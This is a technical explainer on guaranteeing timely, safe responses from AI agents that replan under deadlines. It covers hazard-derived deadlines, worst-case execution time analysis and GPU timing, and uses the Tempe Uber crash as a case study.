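# How to guarantee timely, safe responses from AI agents that replan under deadlines

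## Why a correct response can come too late

A real-time system is a computer system that must produce the correct output by a deadline. For example, the computer that controls a car's antilock brakes must read the wheel speeds, work out whether a wheel has locked, and move the brake valves before the car can spin. Engineers have spent decades developing ways to prove that such software responds on time. Robots and vehicles now also run AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal. Many of these agents contain large neural networks whose response time varies a good deal from one request to the next.

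Even in a simple game, a move that is safe when a model receives the board can be fatal by the time the model answers. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, had AI models play Snake, in which the player steers a snake around a board. The game advanced one step, or tick, every 667 milliseconds, whether or not a new command had arrived. In one recorded game, the model received the state of the board at tick 201 and chose to turn left, which was safe on that board. The answer took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved down, and the left turn sent it into a fatal decoy, which the snake hit at tick 203.

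### Agents that replan, and worlds that wait

An agent repeatedly takes in an observation, computes what to do, and acts. Replanning means making a new plan when new observations make the current one outdated, usually while the agent is still following the old plan. The self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 worked this way. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car started from a mapped route and kept revising its motion plan to avoid other road users whose predicted paths crossed its own.

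The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicyclist, and each time it discarded her tracking history and had to predict her path afresh. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking its designers permitted could no longer prevent one. The designers had also built in a one-second hold on emergency braking to guard against false alarms. That hold took effect in the crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

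The delay at Tempe came from predictions that kept restarting and a deliberate pause for checking, not from slow arithmetic. Replanning latency, the time from requesting a new plan to having it computed, transmitted, checked and in force, has to include such delays as well as the model's running time.

Most agents that use large language models were built for tasks such as editing code or filling in forms, where the world mostly stays unchanged until the program acts. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this conventional setup with a real-time one in a few lines of code. In the conventional loop, the environment moves only after the "think" step finishes. The real-time loop gives the think step a time limit, and if no answer has come by then, the environment moves anyway, with a default action such as continuing in the same direction.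 The models themselves have a related limitation. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a language model typically completes one response before it reads the next input, so a pedestrian who steps out halfway through a response has no influence on it.

Simulators often make the same assumption. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that if a simulator pauses while the model deliberates, its success rates measure what the model decides but not whether it decides in time. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of models on interactive tasks, makes the choice explicit. Each action takes effect after a delay, measured from the observation, which is the model's actual computing time under a "wall clock" and zero under a "paused clock". With zero delay, the left turn in Snake would have taken effect in time.

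### The vocabulary of deadlines

A deadline is the latest moment at which a response can take effect and still be safe or useful. In 1994 Shin and Ramanathan, in *Real-Time Computing*, sorted deadlines by what follows when a system misses them, and engineers still use their three classes:

- A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a system failure, as when antilock brakes release a locked wheel only after the car has begun to spin.
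- It is firm if a late result is merely worthless, as when a robot arm finishes computing its grasp after the part has gone past on the conveyor belt.
- It is soft if a late result loses value gradually, as with video streaming, the example in *RTGPU* (2025), where delays spoil the picture but nothing breaks.

A hard deadline is not necessarily a short one, and choosing the schedule that finishes all the work soonest can mean missing a deadline. Shin and Ramanathan give an example with six tasks on two processors. One schedule finishes all the work by time 26 but misses one task's deadline at time 16. Another takes until time 31 but meets every deadline.

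Suppose a car's brake controller must finish within 10 milliseconds of each wheel-speed reading. Its worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on how long it can run on given hardware without interruption. Say this is 3 milliseconds on the car's processor. Its response time is the time from when it is ready to run until it finishes, including any wait for other tasks. If a more urgent steering task can occupy the processor for 4 milliseconds first, the brake controller's response time may be 7 milliseconds.

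A schedulability test calculates whether every task meets its deadline under a stated scheduling rule. If steering always goes first and runs once every 10 milliseconds, the brake controller finishes within 7 milliseconds and passes. If steering needed 8 milliseconds, the total would rise to 11 and the test would fail. Graceful degradation means giving up functions in a planned order during overload or failure so that the essential ones keep working. For example, an overloaded delivery robot might stop talking to bystanders, then slow down, while continuing to detect obstacles.

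*A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (2025) notes that guarantees for hard deadlines typically come from response-time analysis. This analysis requires a worst-case execution time (WCET) for every task that can delay another.

### Latency and the age of an action

Latency is the wait for an answer. Action age is the time from the observation on which an action is based to the moment the action is applied. In the notation of Pan and colleagues, with t^o for the time of the observation, t^r for the response and t^a for the application of the action:

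latency L = t^r − t^o

action age A = t^a − t^o

Latency differs from the observation's age at the time a response takes effect whenever the finished response has to wait. In the Snake game, latency was 824 milliseconds, but a move can take effect only at a tick. If the observation dates from the very start of tick 201, it was about 1,330 milliseconds old when the turn took effect two ticks later.

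On a physical machine, the gap can be wider. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* measures the age of information from the moment the sensor captures the scene. That age includes perception, communication and queuing delays, so an image may already be old when the model receives it. Some robot models also output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from one computation. When the robot reaches the last action in a one-second chunk, the information behind it is about a second older than it was for the first, so *Physical AI* (2026) calls for a separate age for each action. It also warns that a high action rate doesn't show that actions are on time or based on fresh information. For example, a robot could send its motors fifty commands a second, all computed from a two-second-old image.

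How much a delay matters depends on how much the world changes in the meantime. At 45 miles per hour, the speed limit on the road in Tempe, a car covers about 20 metres in one second.

### How a language model spends its time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are usually pieces of words. *FlowPrefill* (2026) describes the two phases in which a model answers. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and predicts the first new token. During decoding, it generates the rest one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next, until it meets a stopping condition, normally a special end token.

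*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models the two phases with simple formulas. For a prompt of x tokens and an answer of y tokens, on hardware that is handling B requests together:

prefill time = ax² + bx + c

decoding time = y × (d + eB + fBx)

The other letters are constants that depend on the model and the hardware. The prompt length x is known before the model starts. B depends on what else the hardware is doing, which a designer can control on a robot's own computer but usually not on a shared server. The main difficulty is the answer length y. At an illustrative 20 milliseconds per token, a ten-token command takes 0.2 seconds to write. If the model first writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, the same command arrives 20 seconds later.

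The prompt also doesn't determine y, the length of the answer. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 300 prompts through Qwen3-32B 200 times each. The lengths of the answers to a single prompt typically had a standard deviation of about 15% of their mean. For one representative prompt, the mean was 1,946 tokens and the standard deviation was 217. Only two prompts produced answers of the same length every time, and those answers were eight tokens long. Lengths vary because these models draw each token at random from a probability distribution, which makes the stopping point random too. Shi and colleagues show that if the lengths follow a bell curve, which they roughly do, no predictor that sees only the prompt can have an average error below about 0.8 standard deviations.

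That result is about typical error, which is what a server operator cares about, but deadlines depend on the longest answers, where the bell curve fits least well. One of the 300 prompts produced a runaway answer, and the standard deviation for that prompt was 61% of the mean. Adding three standard deviations to the average therefore does not give a WCET. Switching off the random draws would make the length repeatable for a prompt that engineers have already tried, but an agent that replans meets a new prompt nearly every time. A token budget, which caps the tokens a model may generate before it must answer, limits y but does not ensure that the model produces a usable answer within that limit.

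A fixed-size network, such as one that recognises objects in a camera image, is a much easier case. It performs the same arithmetic in the same order for every input, so a crowded street takes no longer to process than an empty one. In *AEG* (2026), a system that runs networks directly on the hardware without an operating system, running time varied by only 0.03% of its mean. Engineers can also calculate a bound in advance. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) uses an analysis tool to derive a WCET for each layer of an image-recognition network, then combines these into a WCET for the whole network. On the processor in *MultiVic* (2025), the start time of each computation can be predicted when the software is compiled. One decoding step of a language model is close to being such a network, apart from the slow growth of the text it has to take into account,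 but the number of steps is not fixed.

### Three strengths of timing claim

People say that a system "meets its deadlines" and may mean any of three things.

"Usually fast" describes a measurement, either an average or a percentile such as "95% of answers arrived within half a second". The measurement holds for the prompts, hardware and load used in the test, and it doesn't show how late the other 5% were.

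**"Late with probability at most p"** limits the chance of missing a deadline. *Physical AI* pairs the physical deadline with a tolerated probability of missing it under the system's actual operating load. *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (2025) uses a stricter version from scheduling theory. It gives each task a probability distribution of execution times instead of a single worst-case execution time, and seeks the probability of a miss under the worst pattern of task arrivals.

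At ten decisions a second, a miss probability of one in a thousand per decision means an average of 36 late decisions an hour. The analysis also treats each execution time as a separate draw, but an agent at a confusing junction will probably think for a long time on several decisions in a row. Its late answers may well cluster at such junctions, where they do the most harm.

Hard deadlines call for a claim that the system is **never late under stated assumptions**. Shin and Ramanathan call a system predictable if its designers can show, before it runs, that it will meet every timing constraint as long as certain assumptions hold, for instance that no more than a given number of faults occur at once. They acknowledge that designers often get "worst-case" values from simulation and testing, and that in rare cases the actual values are higher. One remedy they report is a monitor that records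 each such violation so that engineers can correct the assumed values. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumptions, but an assessor can examine them one by one. More measurement cannot show that a system that is usually fast will never be late, because even a million on-time responses do not limit how long the next one could take.

### On time is not yet safe

All of these claims concern timing, and a system can satisfy the strongest of them while doing something dangerous. The real-time loop of Wen and colleagues always has an action ready at each step because it uses a default when the model is late. In Snake, the default is to keep going straight, possibly into a wall. Their quick agents answered within the limit but went for the nearest food and trapped themselves a few moves later.

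An agent can also cause harm before it responds at all. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had models steer a delivery robot through a simulated city. There were 12.3 times as many collisions when the simulation kept running while the model was thinking as when it paused, and most of them happened while the model was still deciding. In one logged decision, a pedestrian stood in the robot's way and the model sensibly chose to wait for one second, but it took 5.83 seconds to make that choice. The robot hit nobody in that time, but during the previous decision it had collided with a pedestrian while the model was working out which way to turn. Something has to control the machine while the model decides, and designers usually use a fallback controller, a simple controller, verified in advance, that keeps the system safe when the agent is late or wrong.

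## Setting the deadline from the hazard

A fallback controller helps only if it takes over early enough. If a car's fallback is to brake to a stop in its lane, it prevents a collision only while the car still has room to stop. The agent's deadline therefore comes from the hazard, however long the model usually takes. A designer can find it in four steps:

1. Name the hazard, for example hitting an obstacle in the lane.
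2. Find the last moment at which the fallback can still prevent it.
3. Subtract the time needed for everything except deciding: sensing, communication and actuation (the time the brakes or motors take to respond to a command).
4. Subtract a margin for errors in the other figures.

What remains is the agent's time.

### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle sees a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at a steady rate a from speed v stops in v²/2a metres. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) that is 10 metres, so the vehicle can travel another 20 metres before it must brake, which takes 2.0 seconds. If sensing, communication, actuation and margin take 0.5 seconds in total, the agent has 1.5 seconds to decide. With d for the distance to the obstacle:

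time for deciding = (d − v²/2a) / v − fixed delays

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time until braking must start | Time for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 1.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 0.5 s | 0 s |

The deadline depends on the state of the vehicle. An agent that takes one second to answer is in time at 10 m/s but late at 12 m/s, so slowing down gives it more time to respond. A designer can also calculate a speed limit from the agent's response time. If the agent may need a full second, the vehicle must stay below about 11 m/s whenever it can sense only 30 metres ahead.

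*HetSched* (2022), a scheduler for the chips in self-driving vehicles, treats the deadline as inversely proportional to speed. Here, that rule would set the deadline too late. If speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, the rule would cut the time until braking from 2.0 seconds to 1.3, but the correct time is 0.5 seconds because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

*RoboRun* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a drone. In its formula, d is the distance the drone can see, since an obstacle may lie just beyond that. RoboRun takes the stopping distance from simulated flights at various speeds. The basic formula assumes that speed and visibility stay constant until the deadline, so RoboRun also accounts for conditions at the waypoints ahead.

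The deadline keeps changing, so the vehicle has to keep updating it. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) recalculates it from the vehicle's speed each time sensor data arrives. *SEO* (2023) also uses the angle to the obstacle, and stores the deadlines in a table for the vehicle to look up as it drives.

### Delays and moving hazards

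The deadline covers the whole chain from sensor to actuator, but scheduling software usually handles the pieces separately, so the chain can be late even when every piece finishes on time. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes this mismatch in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Suppose data passes through five tasks that each run once every 100 milliseconds. At each task, the data may wait almost 100 milliseconds for the next run and almost 100 more for the result, so the whole trip can take nearly a second. *Work-in-Progress* (2025) splits Autoware's overall time limit into local deadlines, but the designer must still choose their values. The hazard calculation sets the total they must fit within.

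Small delays can cause many more collisions in moving traffic. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) simulated a half-metre-long model car driving at about 3 m/s among six crossing cars. At each 50-millisecond step, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid contact. The "last-feasible-brake deadline" was the last step at which its brakes were still strong enough. In 2,000 scenarios, the car had 309 collisions that braking could still have prevented after the first step. When the researchers delayed every sensor measurement by 100 milliseconds (about 30 centimetres of travel), the number rose to 969.

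They also tested two kinds of hazard alarm, which had to sound at least 0.1 seconds before the deadline to count as timely. In 78 of the 309 collisions, neither alarm was timely. At least one alarm sounded in all 78, but the earliest typically came 0.05 seconds after the deadline. A difference of a tenth of a second can therefore determine whether a correct warning is useful.

When the hazard itself can speed up or brake, the designer has to assume its worst behaviour. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, does this for a car following another. The leader may brake at 6 m/s² while the follower is still accelerating at 2 m/s², so their closing speed can grow by up to 8 m/s every second. If h is the distance to spare beyond the safe gap, the guaranteed time before it runs out is:

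guaranteed time = (√(u² + 2ah) − u) / a

Here a is 8 m/s² and u is 4 m/s, the highest closing speed the design allows when the spare distance reaches zero. With 20 metres to spare, the guaranteed time is 1.8 seconds, and with 5 metres it is 0.7 seconds. Replanning must finish within that time. In Malik's simulations, two schedulers that used only the distance requested new plans too late, and the gap became unsafe at every latency tested, from 10 to 100 milliseconds. The scheduler that measured the margin in seconds kept the gap safe throughout. The guarantee assumes that replanning latency has a known upper bound and that the fallback is safe from any state in which it might take over.

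### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car makers have a standard form of this reasoning in ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. Its central quantity is the fault-tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give the definition: the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, the car must detect the fault and reach a safe state before the interval ends:

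detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The chip maker Texas Instruments likens the interval to the "process safety time" in IEC 61508, a standard for industrial equipment. For a replanning agent, the fault can be a plan that fails to arrive. Detection time is then how long the monitor takes to detect that the plan is missing, and reaction time is how long the fallback takes to make the system safe.

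*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2021) lists the intervals for a BMW self-driving system that was already in road tests. After a failure, the car has 200 milliseconds to activate a working fallback, during which it travels 6 metres at 30 m/s. For a collision caused by leaving the planned path, the interval is zero. No reaction can be fast enough, so the design has to prevent that failure.

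Calculating the deadline from times alone may make it stricter than necessary. In the worked example, the vehicle at 10 m/s would reach the obstacle in 3.0 seconds without braking, and braking to a stop takes 2.0 seconds. Subtracting the two leaves 1.0 second before braking must start, which is half the correct figure because a braking vehicle takes longer to reach the obstacle. Spacecraft manoeuvres have a similar effect. In *Time-Optimal Collision Avoidance Via a Greedy Polynomial Backward Sweep* (2026), which computes the latest moment to begin an avoidance manoeuvre, the manoeuvre can shift the time of closest approach by up to a second.

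In *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), Jones and colleagues say that ISO 26262 gives very little guidance on how to find the fault tolerant time interval or divide it up. They add that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose scoring the danger from 0 to 100, introducing faults in tests, and timing how long the score takes to cross a threshold. They then use the shortest time as the interval. This makes the judgement more consistent, but the shortest time in a set of tests may not be the shortest possible.

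### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car in Tempe had a deadline of this kind, and its software let the deadline pass without recognising any danger. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
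| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

After each reclassification, the software had no tracking history and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted that she would walk across.

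The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and its braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop. At that speed it covers 41 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to prevent the collision. At that moment it still predicted that she would continue along the next lane, and it did not detect the emergency until 0.9 seconds later.

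The car's brakes were stronger than the software was allowed to use. Police found that they could average about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres, a distance the car covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might just have prevented the collision, if the brakes had responded instantly. (The NTSB puts the last moment for a human driver earlier, at 2.1 seconds before impact, because it subtracts the whole stopping time from the time to impact.) But the software's deliberate one-second pause lasted until 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had ruled out hard braking that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

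Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done if Uber had not switched it off. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her movement, partly because the braking gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

A pause for double-checking counts as a fixed delay. In the worked example, a one-second pause would cut the agent's time at 10 m/s from 1.5 seconds to 0.5, and at 12 m/s the fixed delays would exceed the time available. The clock also has to start when the sensors first detect the object and keep running when its classification changes. Otherwise each reclassification would restart the clock while the car kept moving. A designer can't rely on a fault to start the clock either, since Uber's software reported no sensor or system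 failures on that trip. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, kept the tracking history through reclassifications and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. In Uber's simulation of the same events, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Agents without a body

For an agent that manages a power grid, the deadline comes from the physical limits of the equipment it controls. Suppose an overloaded line can run for 60 seconds before its protection disconnects it and blacks out a district. The fallback is to cut power to large customers who have agreed to this, which takes 10 seconds. If measurement and communication take 5 seconds and the margin is another 5, the agent's deadline is 40 seconds. A heavier overload would heat the line faster and shorten the deadline, much as a higher speed does for the vehicle.

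Researchers do not always base deadlines on the hazard. In *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) tested an agent that asks 40 simulated households to use less electricity when their local network is overloaded. The deadlines of 2, 4, 8 and 30 seconds came from the assumed running times of the planning methods, with no calibration to operational data. Such a test can show whether an agent meets a deadline, but not whether meeting it would protect the network.

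Their timings show how much the hazard matters. On a shared server, the language model Llama-3.3-70B took a median of 2.46 seconds to choose a plan, but one answer in twenty took longer than about 24 seconds. The line in the example could wait that long, but the vehicle could do so only if it approached its obstacle at about 1.2 m/s, a slow walking pace.

*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the ISO 26262 intervals to connected software. The system must reach a "controlled state" that its operators agreed on in advance before a fault becomes a failure. This works for a fault that develops at a known rate, such as a disk filling up.

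Deadlines are harder to set in cyber defence. Suppose an intruder has taken over an office laptop, the hazard is that they reach the company's backups, and the fallback is to disconnect the laptop. The last safe moment to disconnect it depends on how fast the intruder moves, and no physical law limits that. A designer can assume a speed based on past attacks, but a faster intruder would break the guarantee. It is safer to disconnect the laptop immediately and then let the agent decide, without a hard deadline, whether to reconnect it. However, each false alarm will interrupt some work.

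### When there is no last safe moment

People and other vehicles can also make the last safe moment impossible to determine exactly. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) deals with unknown intentions by calculating the earliest time another aircraft could cause a collision if it flew in the worst possible way. For all but the simplest models of motion, this calculation requires a lot of computing, which itself takes time.

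On a street, the worst case may leave the agent no time to respond. A pedestrian standing at the kerb 5 metres ahead could step out at any moment, and a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to brake, so even an instant response from the agent would be too late. At 5 m/s the vehicle could barely stop in time, using 2.5 metres for the fixed delays and 2.5 for braking. If driving that slowly past every pedestrian is unacceptable, the designer has to assume that people at the kerb will not step out, and the guarantee holds only while that assumption is true.

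The method also needs a fallback that ends somewhere safe. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (2017) assumes in its safety argument that the vehicle can brake to a stop from any path it is following and then stay stopped indefinitely. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, so the last moment when it can still brake is not necessarily the last safe moment to act.

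## Bounding how long the model takes

At 10 m/s, the agent in the worked example has 1.5 seconds to decide. To show that it will always answer in that time, the designer needs a worst-case execution time (WCET) for the model on the vehicle's own computer. The WCET doesn't include time spent waiting for other tasks, which must be added. The three ways to get a WCET are to calculate a bound from the program and the processor, to measure the program's running time and add a safety margin, and to use statistics to estimate how often a run will exceed a given time.

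### Calculating a bound

Static analysis finds a bound without running the program. A tool splits the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no branches inside, and works out the longest time each block can take. It then looks for the slowest route through the blocks. If block i takes at most c_i and runs x_i times:

WCET bound = the largest possible value of Σ c_i x_i

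Suppose a loop runs at most 100 times, and each pass takes either an 8-microsecond branch or a 12-microsecond branch. Static analysis counts every pass as the slow branch, which gives a bound of 1,200 microseconds, even if no real input takes that branch every time. Without the limit of 100 passes, there would be no bound. A language model also generates its answer in a loop, one token per pass, so static analysis needs a cap on the number of tokens to bound the model's running time.

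It also needs the times c_i, which usually come from detailed documentation of the processor. Manufacturers often keep this documentation secret, according to a paper in the proceedings of the *22nd International Workshop on Worst-Case Execution Time Analysis* (2024). Engineers can measure the blocks instead, but they have to run every block often enough to catch its slowest time. The paper's tool, WORTEX, learns to predict block times from 30,000 measured examples. Its predictions never fell below the actual times, but the processor was a simple low-power chip.

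GPUs, the chips that run most large neural networks, are much harder to analyse. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, in groups called warps (usually 32 threads that execute the same instruction together), and several warps form a thread block. *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation* (Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange, 2025) describes static timing guarantees for GPU software as a problem with no generally accepted solution. The paper bounds the time for a single thread block by adding the time a warp needs on its own to the delay that the other warps can cause.

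The evaluation covered 583 calls to GPU programs and used a simulator because GPU makers do not publish enough detail about their hardware. With a realistic memory delay, the bound was 12% to 15% above the simulated time on average, depending on the order in which the GPU ran the warps. The largest overestimate in any setting was 72%. However, the simulated GPU had no data cache, and its memory requests never delayed one another. The memory-request simplification alone made the simulated GPU run 2.3 times as fast on average, so a real GPU could take much longer than the bound.

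*A Modular Static Cost Analysis for GPU Warp Level Parallelism* (2026) gives exact cost bounds even when threads in the same warp take different branches. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) bounds the finishing time of a whole GPU task and improves on earlier methods by up to 32.8%. But nobody has yet combined such analyses to bound the worst-case execution time of a large model on a commercial GPU.

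Accelerators with fixed instruction timing, such as the MultiVic processor, avoid much of this difficulty for a small network that fits in the chip's own memory. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Timing guarantees for inference of AI models in embedded systems* that many accelerators cannot hold an entire network, so software has to load it in segments. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A bound on its running time would have to include the time to fetch those parameters from external memory, which other parts of the system may also be using.

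### Why the longest measured time is not a bound

Measurement needs no documentation, but it covers only the inputs and conditions that engineers try. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) studies the part of Autoware that estimates a vehicle's position by aligning each laser scan with a map. A new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds. The program adjusts its estimate until the estimate settles or it has made 30 adjustments.

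On one test input, the production version took 32.0 milliseconds in a typical run and 32.4 in the slowest of 3,000 runs. An engineer who saw only those runs might add a generous 50% margin and assume a worst-case execution time of 49 milliseconds. On another input, the same program on the same processor core took up to 988 milliseconds. Takano built that input to be slow, and Autoware's normal checks would have rejected it. But an input that passed the checks, with Autoware's default settings, still took 193 milliseconds, almost twice the time between scans.

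A safety margin of this kind covers the variation between runs of the same input, which was about 1%, but it doesn't guarantee a bound for untested inputs.

Recent measurements can mislead in the same way. *DARIS* (2025), a scheduler for neural networks on GPUs, predicts a network's running time from the longest of its last five runs. The network usually finished within the predicted time in one configuration, but often took longer in another that divided the GPU differently between tasks.

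Takano's remedy is to bound the work separately from the time. A version of the program in the language Rust accepts at most 2,000 scan points, compares each with at most 64 nearby map cells, and makes at most 31 passes over the points:

2,000 × 64 × 31 = 3,968,000 comparisons

This limit holds for every input the program accepts, and one of the constructed inputs reaches it exactly. The time per comparison still depends on the hardware, and the input with the most comparisons is not always the slowest. The slowest run of the Rust version used about 9% fewer comparisons than the maximum. Takano therefore reports the measured times as evidence, not as a certified time bound.

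### Estimating the chance of a late answer

The third route is to estimate a probabilistic WCET, a time that a run exceeds with no more than some small probability. Engineers usually do this with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values such as floods. They keep only the running times above some high threshold u, fit a standard curve to the amounts by which those runs exceed it, and extend the curve beyond the data:

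P(time > u + y, given that time > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, there is a longest possible time. If it is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the probability falls exponentially. If it is positive, very long times are more common.

The estimate can depend heavily on the shape. Suppose 5% of runs take longer than 100 milliseconds and σ is 5 milliseconds. If ξ = 0, one run in a million takes longer than about 154 milliseconds, but if ξ = 0.2, that time rises to about 293 milliseconds. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that assuming one of the three shapes in advance can produce unsafe estimates.

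The method also assumes that the runs are independent and identically distributed, and that test conditions match those in operation. Takano required the data to pass checks for independence and fit before reporting any extrapolation. An agent whose slow answers cluster at difficult junctions would probably fail the independence check. The choice of threshold is another weak point. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025) note in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* that no definitive rule exists for choosing it.

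They avoid the threshold by using an inequality that holds for any distribution. For a running time X and any non-negative function f that never decreases:

P(X ≥ b) ≤ average of f(X) / f(b)

With f(X) = X and an average of 50 milliseconds, at most 10% of runs can take 500 milliseconds or more. Higher powers of X often give a tighter bound, but a few very slow runs can inflate their averages. For one function in Autoware, an earlier method based on powers estimated that one run in a thousand would exceed about twice the longest time measured. Toba and colleagues get tighter bounds by using functions that level off, so that extreme values count for less.

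The inequality holds for the true average, but engineers can only estimate that average from tests. If a rare stall never happened during testing, the estimate doesn't account for it. Toba and colleagues calculate times for probabilities as low as one in 10^15 from a million samples. A million samples contain no direct evidence about events that rare, so the result is reliable only if the future resembles the sample.

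### What the hardware does to each method

Four features of modern hardware make all three methods harder:

| | Static analysis | Measurement with a margin | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caches | The tool must assume slow memory accesses wherever it cannot prove fast ones | Repeating one input keeps its data in the cache and hides slow runs | The mix of fast and slow runs may change in operation |
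| Shared memory | The tool needs a limit on every other program's memory use | Results depend on what else was running | Consecutive runs slow down together, so they are not independent |
| Heat | Converting clock cycles to seconds requires the lowest clock speed | Short tests end before the chip gets hot | The distribution shifts as the chip warms up |
| Closed GPU schedulers | The tool has no published rules to model | A driver update can make old results invalid | Rare stalls may be missing from the sample |

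Memory pressure can change a program's timing abruptly. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) compared neural networks on the CPU and GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. When other software put pressure on memory, the slowest GPU runs became slower, but the overall pattern stayed the same. On the CPU, one of five test runs dropped into a consistently slow mode, which a test of only four runs could easily have missed. The first computation after start-up also behaved differently from later ones, so a test that discards its warm-up runs may not cover an agent that has just restarted.

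When a chip gets hot, it usually lowers its clock speed to cool down, but a neural network's running time doesn't change in proportion. *DVFS-Aware DNN Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured three networks on two Jetson boards and found that above a certain clock speed, a faster clock hardly reduced running time, because memory had become the bottleneck. An engineer therefore can't measure at full speed and scale the result to a slower clock, so the test has to include the slowest clock speed the chip will use.

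A processor core can also slow down when it has little work. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) timed a network on such a core. The network took 88.8 microseconds at 1,000 runs a second, but 228 microseconds at its normal rate of 400 runs a second. A stress test at the higher rate would have given a WCET estimate that was far too low.

Laboratory timings often exclude such effects on purpose. Takano fixed the processor's clock speed and repeated any set of measurements in which the speed shifted by more than 10%. This makes comparisons between two programs fair, but it removes slow periods that a vehicle's WCET must include.

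GPU scheduling adds delays that have little to do with the neural network. *Warp-Level CFG Construction for GPU Kernel WCET Analysis* (2023) notes that the rules for distributing thread blocks are part of the GPU's driver, and *RTGPU* adds that urgent work cannot interrupt a data transfer between the CPU and the GPU. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from NVIDIA, in which an image-recognition network ran 50,000 times while other programs used the same computer's disk and memory. The median run took 0.83 milliseconds, but the slowest took 98 milliseconds longer than the fastest.

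The CPU program that controlled the GPU had its own processor core, but it still had to call NVIDIA's CUDA software for every image, and those calls have no timing guarantees. Sinha and colleagues removed the calls by moving the control loop onto the GPU. Across five networks, the slowest run then took only 9 to 86 microseconds longer than the fastest. Their method requires fixed clock speeds, a fixed memory layout and a reserved share of the GPU for each loop. Even so, the slowest runs took longer with five loops than with one because the loops shared caches and memory. These measurements don't prove an upper bound, but they show that much of a GPU's unpredictability comes from the software that controls it.

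### How TimeBill fits an answer into a time budget

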